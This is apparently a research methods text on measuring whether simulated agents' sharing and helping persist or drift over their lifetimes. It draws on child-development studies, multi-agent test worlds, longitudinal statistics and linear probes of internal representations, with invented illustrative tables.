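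The controls in the last column help separate these cases by testing skill alone. McKee and colleagues showed that clumsiness can easily look like unkindness. When they replaced half of some agents' actions with random ones, prosocial agents became worse at avoiding the coins that hurt their partner, although their orientation had not changed. Improving skill can also look like increasing kindness. In OpenSocialJax's version of Clean Up, Guo and colleagues saw cleaning spread to more team members over time for only one of eight models, Qwen3.5-4B. They attribute this to its agents' late mastery of the cleaning tools rather than to growing cooperation.

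In social dilemmas, the researcher also has to control what the other players do. In *SocialJax*, a collection of nine social-dilemma worlds, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that apples grew in their version of Clean Up only if at least three agents cleaned. An agent that refuses to clean alone may simply have noticed that cleaning alone is useless. To account for this, the researcher can script the agent's partners so that none, two or four of them clean, and see how the agent responds to each number at every age.

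### Cost, partner, novelty and audience

An easy test can miss a large change in behaviour. For example, an agent might pass food to a hungry partner two steps away 98% of the time both early and late in life, while its rate at 12 steps falls from 80% to 50%. Testing several distances lets the researcher find the distance at which the agent shares half the time, which can change even while the rate at short distances stays near 100%.

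The choice of partner can matter even more. When Paz and colleagues visited children at 18 months, 37% comforted their mother when she pretended to hurt herself, and only 10% comforted the experimenter. A test battery should include the agent's old partner, a familiar neighbour and a stranger. Some strangers should show hunger in the usual way and others in a new way, to help distinguish an agent that misreads the signal from one that is unfriendly.

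To introduce novelty, the researcher changes the place, the food or the obstacle but keeps the need the same. Novelty can make the task harder, so the control has to use the same new setting.

Varying the audience requires a condition in which the agent gives food anonymously. Removing bystanders is not enough, because an agent with Approval Reward may also want the good opinion of the partner who receives the food. In the anonymous condition, the agent sees its partner through one-way glass and sends food down a chute that others also use. The researcher must also check that the agent knows it is unobserved, for example by offering it food that belongs to a stronger rival. An agent that understands audiences will take the food only when the rival cannot see the agent.

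How openly the partner asks also matters. Among the children who shared their snack at 36 months, 63% did so only after the experimenter asked for some, so a test that always included a request would have been a poor measure of their initiative. Paz and colleagues found that children who picked up the crayons unprompted spent 91% of the available time helping, compared with 52% for those who waited for a cue. None of the 19 toddlers who shared only on request at 18 months shared spontaneously at 36 months, while 6 of the 19 who had needed only a gesture did. These groups are small, but the difference is a good reason to record which cue finally produced the help. In another study that Dunfield describes, the experimenter used up to eight increasingly specific cues, and children aged 30 months needed fewer than those aged 18 months.

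### Keeping tests comparable across ages

A test can stay the same while its meaning changes. A failure to share may reflect poor recognition of hunger in a young agent and a belief about the partner in an old one. Changing the test to suit the agent's age creates the opposite problem, which the toddler study illustrates well. (Its purpose was to compare children with one another, and Paz and colleagues did not set out to measure changes in the average.)

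Of the toddlers who fetched the pen at 18 months, 36% did so within five seconds. Of the children who picked up crayons at 36 months, a similar share, 40%, started spontaneously in the five seconds before the experimenter gave a cue. The toddlers had 15 seconds before a cue, and 84% of those who helped did so in that time. The older children had less time because the researchers thought that a longer wait would seem artificial to them.

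The rise in comforting also depends on the tasks. The mother's pretended injury was nearly the same at both ages, though she cried for 60 seconds at 18 months and 40 seconds at 36 months. The share of children who comforted her barely changed, from 37% to 40%. The share who comforted the experimenter rose from 10% to 47%, but she had a hurt knee the first time and a broken doll the second. Children may find it easier to help with a broken doll than with a hurt knee.

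Sharing nearly doubled, and most of the increase came from children who shared on request. They rose from about 17% of all children at 18 months to 46% at 36 months, while spontaneous sharers rose from about 4% to 15%. Even this comparison is uncertain, because the procedure changed with age. The experimenter held out her bowl to the toddlers before asking aloud, but the researchers thought this was too strong a hint for the older children and left it out. Some older children who would have responded to the bowl may have waited for the question.

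Anchor items, which stay exactly the same throughout the agent's life, including their time limits and cues, reduce this problem. But an item that challenges a young agent may be trivial for an old one, so the battery also needs items of increasing difficulty. Dunfield's review suggests suitable levels for practical help. Children of 14 and 18 months return a dropped object when an adult notices and reaches for it. By 30 months they also return objects whose loss the adult has not noticed. Three-year-olds will ignore a request for a cup they know is broken and bring one that works.

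Psychologists often place such items on a common scale with the formula

P(help) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *d*))),

where *θ* is the agent's readiness to help and *d* is the item's difficulty. If the two are equal, the agent helps half the time. Suppose that an anchor item has a difficulty of 0, and the agent helps in 50% of trials when young and 80% when old. Its *θ* has then risen from 0 to ln 4, or about 1.39. If the old agent helps half the time on a new, harder item, that item's difficulty is also 1.39, and the formula gives a helping rate of 20% for the young agent, which never took it.

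This works only if the items keep their relative difficulty, so the agent's performance on two anchor items should rise or fall together. If it improves on one and gets worse on the other, it has probably learned something specific to one of the situations, and the researcher should report the two results separately. Because a software agent does not get bored, it can also take the entire ladder at every checkpoint, which leaves much less to estimate.

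### Existing multi-agent test worlds

Several research groups have built worlds in which agents can cooperate or exploit one another. The best-known collection is Melting Pot. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced it with about 85 test scenarios, and Agapiou and colleagues expanded it to more than 250 scenarios in over 50 worlds. Agents train in a world and are then tested there with partners they have never encountered. In some scenarios they outnumber these partners, while in others they are in the minority and have to adapt to their partners' conventions.

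Melting Pot is useful for testing how an agent treats strangers. Its scripted partners are useful too, such as one that cleans the river only if others are cleaning. But its main score is the tested agents' own reward, so a successful exploiter can score well. A researcher interested in dispositions would use the secondary measure that Agapiou and colleagues propose, which is the tested agents' effect on the rewards of their unfamiliar partners.

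Even that number needs checking against behaviour. In one cooking scenario, an agent that acted at random did better than every trained agent because it stayed out of its competent partners' way. In Coins, none of the trained agents had learned to cooperate, yet they appeared to do very well after the researchers rescaled their scores against a random agent's, only because the random agent did so badly.

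In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues rebuilt some of these worlds to run on graphics processors. Their system runs a billion steps of Coins in three hours, compared with about 150 hours for Melting Pot with a common training library, which makes it far more practical to follow many agents over long lifetimes. They also measure behaviour directly, for instance by counting the river tiles agents clean, or the blue mushrooms they eat, which reward every agent except the one that eats them.

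Some of these measures would mislead in a lifetime study. The orchard worlds are scored by the number of apples left, which stays high if the agents pick nothing, so an agent that had stopped functioning would appear restrained. Coins is scored by how many coins of its own colour an agent collects. Selfish agents collected about 101 and agents trained on a shared reward collected 164, a smaller gap than between their average returns of 39 and 164. Counting the harmful coins that an agent could have reached but did not take would separate the two groups better.

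OpenSocialJax offers plenty of novelty because it adds hidden rules, such as which combinations of tools clean which kinds of waste, and can draw on tens of millions of combinations. Guo and colleagues also record how many rules each agent has discovered, which helps to separate what an agent knows from what it is willing to do. In mixed teams, they placed one Claude Opus 5.5 agent with four other models. It kept cleaning the river to its own disadvantage while two of the others almost stopped, but in the orchard it stopped showing restraint, so testing it in only one of the games would have given a one-sided picture. So far they have tested only language models, and they describe training learning agents to adapt to the hidden rules as an open challenge.

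None of SocialJax's nine worlds has a distressed partner to comfort. An apple is always worth points, so partners never get full, and a researcher cannot run a version in which the partner needs nothing. Its faster training option uses one network for all agents, so a researcher cannot track an individual agent's development, though a slower option gives each agent its own network. A lifetime study could use SocialJax's speed, dilemmas and scripted partners, but would have to add bodies with changing needs.

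### A food-sharing item in full

The agent stands in a corridor with one portion of food. A hatch is four steps away, next to a window through which the agent can see its partner. At the start of every trial, the researcher sets the agent's energy to 60% and the partner's to 20%. The agent then has 20 steps in which to eat the portion or give it up by walking to the hatch and passing it through.

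In the version without need, the partner's energy is 90%, and it stands in the same place and makes the same movements but shows no sign of hunger. In the control for skill, the partner is again full, and the hatch leads to a machine that gives the agent two portions in return for one. The agent has to walk the same distance and perform the same action, but only for its own profit. Such machines must also exist in the agent's ordinary world, because it cannot learn about them during the test, when learning is switched off.

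Half of the trials are public, with the partner and two neighbours watching. The others are anonymous, with one-way glass and a shared chute. The table gives invented results for three checkpoints, with 100 trials of each version.

| Stage reached | Passes food to a hungry partner | Passes food to a full partner | Uses the machine | Strength *h* | *h* divided by machine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
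| Recognises others | 48 | 12 | 55 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Predicts needs | 80 | 10 | 96 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Plans ahead | 50 | 8 | 97 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Between the first two checkpoints, *h* nearly doubles, but so does the agent's success rate with the machine. Dividing *h* by the success rate roughly corrects for skill, assuming that the agent fumbles as often when it shares as when it works for itself. This correction removes most of the apparent growth in generosity. Later, *h* drops by 0.28 even though the agent uses the machine as well as before, and the drop is several times the sampling error of about 0.08 for a difference between two checkpoints.

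Splitting the trials by audience narrows down the explanation, because sharing fell sharply only in the anonymous trials. Between the second checkpoint and the last, the number of anonymous trials in which the agent fed its hungry partner fell from 39 of 50 to 11 of 50. The number of public trials in which it did so hardly changed, going from 41 of 50 to 39 of 50.

The researcher would then repeat the item with longer walks, other partners and unfamiliar surroundings. Three distances, three partners, two settings and two kinds of audience make 36 combinations. Running each of the three versions 100 times per combination takes 10,800 trials, or at most 216,000 steps, at each checkpoint. SocialJax can simulate that many steps of Clean Up in under half a second when the agents act at random, although a planning agent would need much longer to choose its actions.

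The agent may have shared for approval all along, rather than sincerely at first, and only later learned to recognise when there was no approval to gain. The test with the rival's food may support this explanation. If the agent took that food at the second checkpoint whether or not the rival could see it, it did not yet understand when others were watching.

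## Statistics that separate stability from change

Repeating a behavioural battery throughout an agent's life produces a table of scores, with a row for each test situation and a column for each checkpoint. Whether the disposition has changed depends on what the researcher compares. A group of agents may share half as much as before while the most generous agent remains the most generous. An agent may also share as often as before, but with fewer others.

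### Four kinds of change

Let *h*ᵢ(*s*, *t*) be the strength of agent *i*'s disposition in situation *s* at age *t*, and let *h*ᵢ(*t*) be its average over all *S* situations. For *N* agents tested at ages 1 and 2, a researcher can calculate four quantities.

| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Change in the average | mean of *h*ᵢ(2) − mean of *h*ᵢ(1), over all agents |
| Consistency of rank order | *ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*ᵢ² / [*N*(*N*² − 1)] |
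| Change within one agent | *D*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ(2) − *h*ᵢ(1) |
| Change in the pattern across situations | *P*ᵢ = √( Σₛ[*h*ᵢ(*s*, 2) − *h*ᵢ(*s*, 1) − *D*ᵢ]² / *S* ) |

In the formula for rank order, *d*ᵢ is the number of places that agent *i* has moved in the ranking. The formula gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses. *P*ᵢ measures how unevenly an agent's conduct has changed, and is zero if the conduct became stronger or weaker by the same amount in every situation.

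Suppose that four agents share with a hungry partner on 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent of trials. They never feed a full partner, so these rates are also their strengths. Later they share on 45, 40, 35 and 30 per cent of trials. The average has fallen from 75 to 37.5 per cent, but every agent has kept its rank, so *ρ* is 1. If the later rates were instead 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent, the average would still be 75, but *ρ* would be −1 and the initially most generous agent would have dropped 30 percentage points.

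A single agent's average can also stay the same when its behaviour changes. Suppose an agent feeds its partner on 80 per cent of trials, a neighbour on 50 and strangers on 20, and later feeds all of them on 50 per cent. *D* is zero, but *P* is about 24 points.

Similar combinations occur in people. *Co-occurring Trajectories of Direct Aggression and Prosocial Behaviors in Childhood* (Ettekal and Mohammadi, 2020) reviews evidence that physical and verbal aggression usually declines as children grow up, while the more aggressive children tend to stay more aggressive than their peers.

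Rank order compares agents within a group, so it cannot be computed from a single agent's lifetime. A developer can use it to check whether an early test identifies the agents that will later be the most generous. Whether any of them will still feed a hungry partner depends on the level of each agent's scores, which rank order does not measure.

### Test reliability and the correction for noise

Chance affects every score, and it makes rank order look less consistent than it is. A test's reliability is the share of the variation between scores that comes from real differences between agents:

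reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance due to chance)

In a large population with the same spread as the four agents, the early test has a reliability of only 0.42 with 10 trials per agent and 0.88 with 100. The later test has a reliability of 0.57 even with 100 trials, because the agents' true rates have moved closer together and chance can more easily change their order.

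To estimate the correlation that perfectly reliable tests would have produced, a researcher can divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected *r* = observed *r* / √(reliability at age 1 × reliability at age 2)

Correcting an observed correlation of 0.48 for reliabilities of 0.64 and 0.81 gives 0.48 / (0.8 × 0.9), or about 0.67. In the population whose sharing halved, the true correlation is 1, but tests with 100 trials would give only about 0.71. The correction would recover the true value, but it would not show that sharing had halved.

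The correction increases both the estimate and its uncertainty. With 30 agents, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.48 runs from about 0.15 to 0.72. After correction it runs from 0.20 to 0.99, even if the reliabilities are exactly right. If the researcher underestimates the reliabilities, the corrected correlation can exceed 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. With reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, for example, 0.48 becomes 1.07.

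The correction also assumes that the errors at the two ages are unrelated, which may be false if the same person rates a child both times. A parent who overrates the child at one age will probably do so at the other, and this shared error raises the observed correlation before the correction raises it further. Test layouts can have the same effect on agents. If a corridor suits an agent's usual way of walking, that agent will score too high at every checkpoint that uses it.

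Choosing the right kind of reliability is also difficult. For *Links between self-regulation patterns and prosocial behavior trajectories*, Ritgens, Bondü and Warschburger (2024) asked German parents to rate their children on five statements, such as "likes to share with other children". The correlation between the first ratings and those about three years later was 0.51. The reliabilities were 0.64 and 0.69, and correcting for them would raise the correlation to about 0.76. But those reliabilities measure how well the five answers agree on one occasion. A parent who was annoyed with the child that day might rate the child lower on all five, and the answers would still agree.

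Repeating the questionnaire would help reveal such errors. *Prosociality from early adolescence to young adulthood* (Toseeb, Pickles and colleagues, 2017) reports a test–retest correlation of 0.62 for the same questionnaire, but a correlation of only 0.34 between parents' and young people's ratings. Changing the rater can therefore affect the results more than repeating the test.

Every trial run on a frozen copy of an agent starts from the same state. If the checkpoint was saved just after the agent quarrelled with its partner, the quarrel will affect every trial. To estimate reliability in a way that accounts for such temporary states, a researcher can save several checkpoints close together and correlate their scores across agents. This works as long as the checkpoints are too close together for much lasting change. Correcting for unreliability still does not help if the test measures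 something different at a later age.

### Long-term studies of children

In human studies, the result depends heavily on the measure. Hay, Paine and colleagues (2021), in *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, followed firstborn children in Wales and asked each child's mother, father and another person who knew the child well to rate the child's prosocial behaviour. Ratings at 18 months correlated at 0.68 with those at about three years, which suggests fairly consistent differences between children.

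The same researchers also watched the children at staged birthday parties, first at age one and again at two and a half. Each child met one or more unfamiliar children, and observers counted how often the child offered them toys during 20 minutes of free play. Half of the children offered a toy at the first party and 48% did at the second, and the average rate of sharing did not change significantly. But the correlation between the two parties was −0.13, so children who shared more than others at the first party were, if anything, slightly less likely to do so at the second.

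The raters drew on long experience of a child, whereas each party was one brief occasion. The ratings at about three years did not correlate with sharing at the second party. The raters were usually the same people both times, so their settled opinions may account for some of the 0.68. Correcting that figure for reliability would also be risky because Hay and colleagues estimated the children's scores with a statistical model fitted to both ages together, which may already have removed some of the noise.

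Other children's behaviour also affected the observations. When a friend visited at 18 months, children who received more offers from the guest tended to make more themselves (a within-pair correlation of 0.34). An agent's score could likewise depend on its partners' behaviour, which is another reason to script that behaviour.

In the tasks that Paz and colleagues gave children, comforting and sharing became more common between 18 and 36 months, but the children's rank order was only slightly consistent. The correlations over time were 0.15 for practical help, 0.24 for comforting, and 0.22 or 0.23 for sharing, depending on how the researchers scored it. When they used several tasks to estimate the tendencies underlying the behaviour, the links from one age to the next were 0.32 for helping and comforting combined and 0.19 for sharing. Neither was statistically significant at the 5% level.

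| Study and measure | Who judged | Ages | Correlation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hay and colleagues, ratings | Parents and a third person | 1.5 to about 3 | 0.68 | Rose |
| Hay and colleagues, sharing at parties | Trained observers | 1 to 2.5 | −0.13 | No significant change |
| Paz and colleagues, sharing a snack | Trained observers | 1.5 to 3 | 0.22–0.23 | Rose |
| Ritgens and colleagues, ratings | Parents | About 8 to 11 | 0.51 | Almost unchanged |

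*Consistency and Development of Prosocial Dispositions* (Eisenberg, Guthrie and colleagues, 1999) reports on 32 children who were observed in preschool at ages four and five, then tested or questioned repeatedly until they were 23 or 24. Children who shared without being asked in preschool tended to give more of their earnings to charity at ages 9 to 12. They also described themselves as more sympathetic in adolescence and early adulthood, and their friends agreed. Neither sharing on request nor spontaneous helping, which usually required little sacrifice, predicted later measures more often than expected by chance.

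These results support using costly, unprompted sharing in a lifetime battery, but they rest on only about two acts of sharing per child. Observers watched each child for 70 to 113 two-minute periods, and the average child shared spontaneously 0.023 times per period. In a sample of 32, a correlation must reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant, so the significant ones may well overstate the true relationship, and several were only marginally significant. *Prosocial development in early adulthood* (2002) likewise reports that adults' prosocial dispositions were related to their empathy and prosocial behaviour at much younger ages.

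Average behaviour can change over the same years. Toseeb and colleagues summarise earlier research in which prosocial behaviour usually increased in early childhood. In some studies it then declined during adolescence and possibly recovered around early adulthood. Large individual shifts, such as from low to high, were uncommon.

A steady average can also hide individual change. Ritgens and colleagues collected ratings in 2012, 2013 and 2015 from the parents of children in a sample of 1,657. The average hardly moved, from 8.29 to 8.25 and then 8.34 out of 10. The researchers then searched the 1,461 children with suitable data for groups whose members' ratings followed similar curves. They found four: 62% stayed high, 20% increased, 10% decreased and 9% stayed low (rounded). The increases and decreases largely cancelled out in the average.

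The four groups are a convenient summary, but children may vary continuously. A model with five groups did better on two measures of fit, but one of its groups contained only 1% of the children. With only three ratings per child, chance can also have a large effect. A child whose first rating happened to be too low would probably get a higher one next time, without having become any kinder.

These figures are not targets for artificial agents. A correlation of 0.68 would show that agents were as stable as Welsh toddlers only if the measure, the interval and the differences between individuals were comparable. Even then, the correlation would not be a good result if all the agents had stopped sharing.

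### Random seeds as a sample

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. It determines the network's initial weights, the agent's exploratory actions and often the layout of its world. Thirty runs with different seeds therefore show how much chance affects one design in one kind of world. People also differ in their genes, families and surroundings, so to study a more humanlike population, a researcher would have to vary the agents' bodies, drives, upbringing and companions too.

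This makes rank order hard to interpret. If every seed produces an agent with an 80% chance of sharing on each trial throughout life, scores differ only through noise, and the expected correlation between ages is zero. The design would then show no rank-order consistency, even though it is as reliable as a design can be.

Agents that grow up together are not independent samples either, because one aggressive agent can make its companions warier. If 30 agents live in ten shared worlds, the safest sample size to assume is ten. Researchers can separate the effects of the initial network and the world by giving each its own random seed. For example, running five initial networks through the same six worlds produces 30 lifetimes and shows whether a loss of sharing depends more on the network or on what happened to it.

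More trials cannot make up for too few lifetimes. The standard error of the average change is

√[(*σ*² + *e*²) / *N*],

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the true changes between lifetimes, *e* is the error in measuring one agent's change, and *N* is the number of independent lifetimes. Suppose that *σ* is 15 percentage points and agents share on about 70% of trials.

| Lifetimes | Trials per checkpoint | Standard error of the average change |
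|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 5.2 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 4.8 points |
| 30 | 100 | 3.0 points |

Tripling the number of lifetimes helps much more than a tenfold increase in trials, which makes little difference. After estimating *σ* from a pilot study, a researcher can run about 8(*σ*² + *e*²)/*δ*² lifetimes to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting an average change of size *δ*. With 100 trials per checkpoint, detecting a change of 10 points requires about 21 lifetimes, and detecting a change of 5 points requires about 85.

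The number of trials matters more when judging an individual agent. The 95% margin of error on one agent's change is about 13 points either way with 100 trials per checkpoint, and 6 with 450.

Estimating the rate of rare collapses takes far more lifetimes. If none of *N* lifetimes ends in a collapse, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*N*. Thirty lifetimes without a collapse are compatible with a rate of almost 10%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 such lifetimes.

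### Following scores over many checkpoints

Two checkpoints can show that something changed, but not how. Suppose six agents of one design have lived in separate worlds. At each of four checkpoints, every agent completed 450 trials with a hungry recipient and 450 with a full one, split equally among its partner, a neighbour and strangers. The table gives invented values of *h*, averaged over these recipients.

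| Agent | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Change from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 | +0.01 |
| B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.68 | +0.02 |
| C | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| D | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| E | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.42 | −0.26 |
| F | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 | −0.02 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.05 |

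A growth curve describes each agent's scores with a starting level and a rate of change. In the simplest version,

*h*ᵢ(*t*) = *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ*t* + error,

where *a*ᵢ is the agent's starting level and *b*ᵢ its slope. Researchers usually fit all the agents together, to estimate both the average slope and how much the slopes differ. Here the average slope is −0.02 per checkpoint, which describes none of the agents well. Five of them have slopes within 0.01 of zero, and E has a slope of −0.10.

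Even the straight line fitted to E is misleading, because E did not decline steadily. Change-point detection looks for the age at which scores shift. For each possible break, the researcher fits one average before it and another after it, then adds up the squared errors. For E, a break after the second checkpoint leaves a total squared error of 0.0005, compared with 0.011 for the straight line. Sampling noise alone would leave about 0.001, so a sudden drop fits well and a gradual decline does not. Because trying many breaks can turn up one that fits well by chance, the researcher should also run the search on simulated agents that never change and count how often it finds an equally large drop.

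Time-to-failure analysis asks how long agents keep a disposition. The definition of failure has to come first, since even a reliable agent will probably lapse once if a researcher tests it often enough. One reasonable definition is a fall of more than 0.10 from the first checkpoint that is still present at the next test. The estimated chance of lasting beyond age *t* is then

*S*(*t*) = product of (1 − failures / agents still under observation),

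with one term for each age up to *t* at which an agent fails. Suppose that one of ten agents fails at the third checkpoint, another run then crashes for unrelated reasons, and two of the remaining eight agents fail at the fifth. The estimate is 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68. The crashed run counts for as long as it lasted, so the researcher need not pretend that it succeeded or discard it. This method ignores recovery, however. An agent that starts sharing again still counts as a failure.

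Continual-learning researchers have scores for an agent that learns several tasks in turn. Let *R*(*k*, *j*) be the agent's performance on task *j* after it finishes training on task *k*, and let *T* be the number of tasks.

backward transfer = average over *j* < *T* of [*R*(*T*, *j*) − *R*(*j*, *j*)]

forgetting = average over *j* < *T* of [best earlier *R*(*k*, *j*) − *R*(*T*, *j*)]

The forgetting score compares the agent's final performance on task *j* with its best performance from the end of training on that task through the second-to-last stage. Backward transfer instead compares final performance with performance just after the agent learned the task.

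Suppose an agent learns to share with its partner, then to build shelters, then to hunt. It shares on 60% of trials after the first stage, 90% after the second and 70% after the third. For sharing, backward transfer is +10 points and forgetting is 20 points. Both are correct because the agent ends up sharing more than when it first learned to, but less than after the second stage.

The forgetting score can overstate forgetting because the best of several noisy scores is usually too high. If an agent's true sharing rate stays at 70% and it is tested with 100 trials at each of five earlier checkpoints, its best score will average about 75%. It will therefore seem to have forgotten about five points, on average, without having changed. For a social disposition, *R* should also be a measure of conduct, such as *h*, rather than the agent's reward.

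### From the table to a verdict

Suppose the researcher set the margin for persistence at 0.10 before the study began, and a recipient belongs to the agent's range if *h* for that recipient is above 0.40. All six agents still learn new puzzles at normal speed and operate the food machine as well as before, so a loss of learning ability or skill does not explain the results.

The average fell by 0.05, which is inside the margin. But with only six lifetimes, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.16 to +0.06. It includes zero and extends beyond −0.10, so the result for the average is inconclusive. The rank correlation between the first and last checkpoints is fairly high, at 0.77, but it doesn't show how far E has fallen.

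For a single agent, the margin of error for a change is about 0.07. E's drop of 0.26 is far larger and was already present at the third checkpoint, so E has drifted. For each of the other five agents, the whole interval for the change lies within 0.10 of zero, so the strength of their dispositions has persisted.

The researcher still has to check the pattern across recipients, and there A turns out to have changed.

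| Recipient | A at checkpoint 1 | A at checkpoint 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Neighbour | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Strangers | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.71 |

*P* is 0.19, although A's average barely moved. Strangers have dropped out of A's range, and its score with them fell by 0.26, about four times the standard error. The researcher made 18 comparisons (six agents with three kinds of recipient), so about one would cross the 5% threshold by chance, but chance is very unlikely to produce a drop this large. If A's score with strangers was also low at the third checkpoint, say 0.32, the change has lasted and counts as drift.

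If the ranges of B, C, D and F are unchanged, four lifetimes show persistence and two show drift. Agents of this design can lose some of their generosity, but six lifetimes are too few to estimate precisely how often this happens. Two cases out of six are compatible with a true drift rate anywhere from 4% to 78%. If a third of 60 lifetimes drifted, the range would narrow to about 22% to 47%.

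## Reading social values from internal representations

Agent A's sharing with strangers fell by almost half between the first checkpoint and the last. It may have stopped recognising their hunger, or it may have still recognised it but valued feeding them less. Its scores can't distinguish between the two. To tell which happened, a researcher can examine the agent's internal activity, the numbers that its networks compute between an observation and an action. The main tool is a probe, a simple model trained to extract one piece of information from this activity.

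### From internal activity to a score

Suppose the researcher wants to know whether the food-sharing agent represents its partner's hunger. The researcher puts a frozen copy of the agent in 2,000 situations and records the activity of one layer of its network each time. If the layer has 128 units, each situation produces a list of 128 numbers, *x*. The simulator supplies the label, which is 1 if the partner is hungry and 0 if it is full. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

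score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₂₈*x*₁₂₈ + *b*

P(hungry) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Fitting the probe means adjusting the weights *w* and the offset *b* until the predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. A penalty on large weights usually keeps the probe from fitting chance patterns in the data. For example, a probe on two units with weights of 1.5 and −0.5 and an offset of −1 gives activity of (2, 1) a score of 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 82%. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activity, and the score depends only on how far the activity extends in that direction.

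The researcher then tests the probe on new situations, which should differ in kind from those used in training. A probe trained only on meetings in a meadow might have learned to detect how the meadow looks at feeding time instead of hunger. Testing it in a forest, with unfamiliar neighbours, would reveal this. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hungry case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen full one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

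The labels for the food-sharing agent should also reflect what it could have known. If its partner has just eaten behind a wall, the simulator lists the partner as full, but the agent has good reason to represent it as hungry. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) dealt with a similar problem in models that process images and text, by training separate probes for a character's beliefs and for those of an observer with complete information. The agent's own hunger should vary independently of its partner's. In a drought, for example, both go hungry together, so a probe for one would appear to detect the other.

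### Recognising hunger, valuing its relief and acting

To feed a hungry partner for the partner's sake, an agent has to represent the partner's hunger, value relieving it, and act on that value. A probe for the partner's hunger tests only whether the agent represents it.

If the agent has a value function, the researcher can measure how its output depends on the partner's state. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used this approach on a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They predicted the program's estimate of the game's outcome from a set of human chess concepts and tracked the weight of each concept. The equivalent for an agent that is holding food might be

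value ≈ *c*₀ + *c*₁ × (partner hungry) + *c*₂ × (agent hungry) + *c*₃ × (other food nearby),

where *c*₁ is the extra value that the agent assigns to being beside a hungry partner instead of a full one. A positive *c*₁ could still have a selfish cause. If hungry animals lead the way to food, the agent may value its partner's hunger as a guide. The researcher should therefore take this measurement in a closed room with nothing else to eat.

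The researcher can set the extra value by hand to test whether it changes the agent's behaviour. The table gives invented results for an agent whose sharing has faded.

| Measurement | Early in life | Late in life |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings in which the agent feeds its hungry partner | 80% | 25% |
| AUC of the probe for the partner's hunger | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Extra value of being beside a hungry partner with food | 0.90 | 0.15 |
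| Meetings with feeding after the researcher sets the extra value to 0.90 | 80% | 78% |

The old agent recognises hunger about as well as before and still acts on its values, but it no longer places much value on feeding its partner. It may still recognise hunger because this is useful for other purposes, such as predicting which neighbours will try to steal food.

Other agents might show a different pattern. In Nijjer's grid worlds, the value estimates for an old task survived while the actor lost the ability to perform it. If the food-sharing agent had the same problem, its extra value would still be about 0.90, and setting it by hand would change nothing.

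### When the representation itself changes

A probe that worked on the young agent may fail on the old one even if the old agent recognises hunger perfectly. Learning changes what each unit responds to, so the same hunger can produce a different pattern of activity.

There are two ways to probe for hunger at later checkpoints. One is to apply the original probe's weights and offset to the new activity, which tests whether the agent still represents hunger in the same way. The other is to refit the probe at every checkpoint, with the same situations and labels, which tests whether the information is available in any form.

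The remaining method, alignment, runs both checkpoints through the same situations and rotates the new activity to match the old as closely as possible. If the rows of *X*₁ and *X*₂ hold the old and new activity in each situation, the researcher finds the rotation *R* that minimises the total squared difference between *X*₂*R* and *X*₁. (This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and its solutions can include reflections.) The old probe then scores the rotated activity. A more flexible transformation that could also stretch some directions and shrink others might amplify a faint trace of hunger until it looked like a strong signal. The researcher should fit the rotation on some situations and test the probe on others.

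Alignment matters even more when comparing agents that started from different random seeds. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) explains that units in different networks have no natural correspondence, so unit 17 in one agent may be unrelated to unit 17 in another.

| Carried forward | After alignment | Refitted | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Works | The agent still represents hunger in much the same way |
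| Fails | Works | Works | The whole representation has rotated, but hunger has kept its place within it |
| Fails | Fails | Works | The agent represents hunger in a new way relative to everything else |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | A linear probe can no longer find hunger in this layer |

Even if both the carried-forward probe and the refitted probe fail, the agent may still have the information. The information might have moved to another layer or taken a form that a weighted sum cannot detect. If only the refitted probe fails, the researcher probably used too little data to refit it.

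The better a probe separates hungry from full partners at first, the more accurate it stays when the direction for hunger rotates. Let *d* be the gap between the average scores for hungry and full partners, in standard deviations. If the scores in each case follow a bell curve with the same spread, then AUC = Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the direction for hunger then turns by an angle *θ* and nothing else changes, the gap measured by the old probe shrinks to *d* cos *θ*. With *d* = 3, a moderate turn of 30° lowers the AUC only slightly, from 0.98 to 0.97, while a turn of 60° lowers it to 0.86 and a turn of 90° to 0.50.

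Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four language models and applied them unchanged to two later versions of each. The relevant direction had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUC on the main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Larger rotations did not lead to clearly larger losses. Refitted probes outperformed the original ones in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033, so the original probes slightly understated how much information was there.

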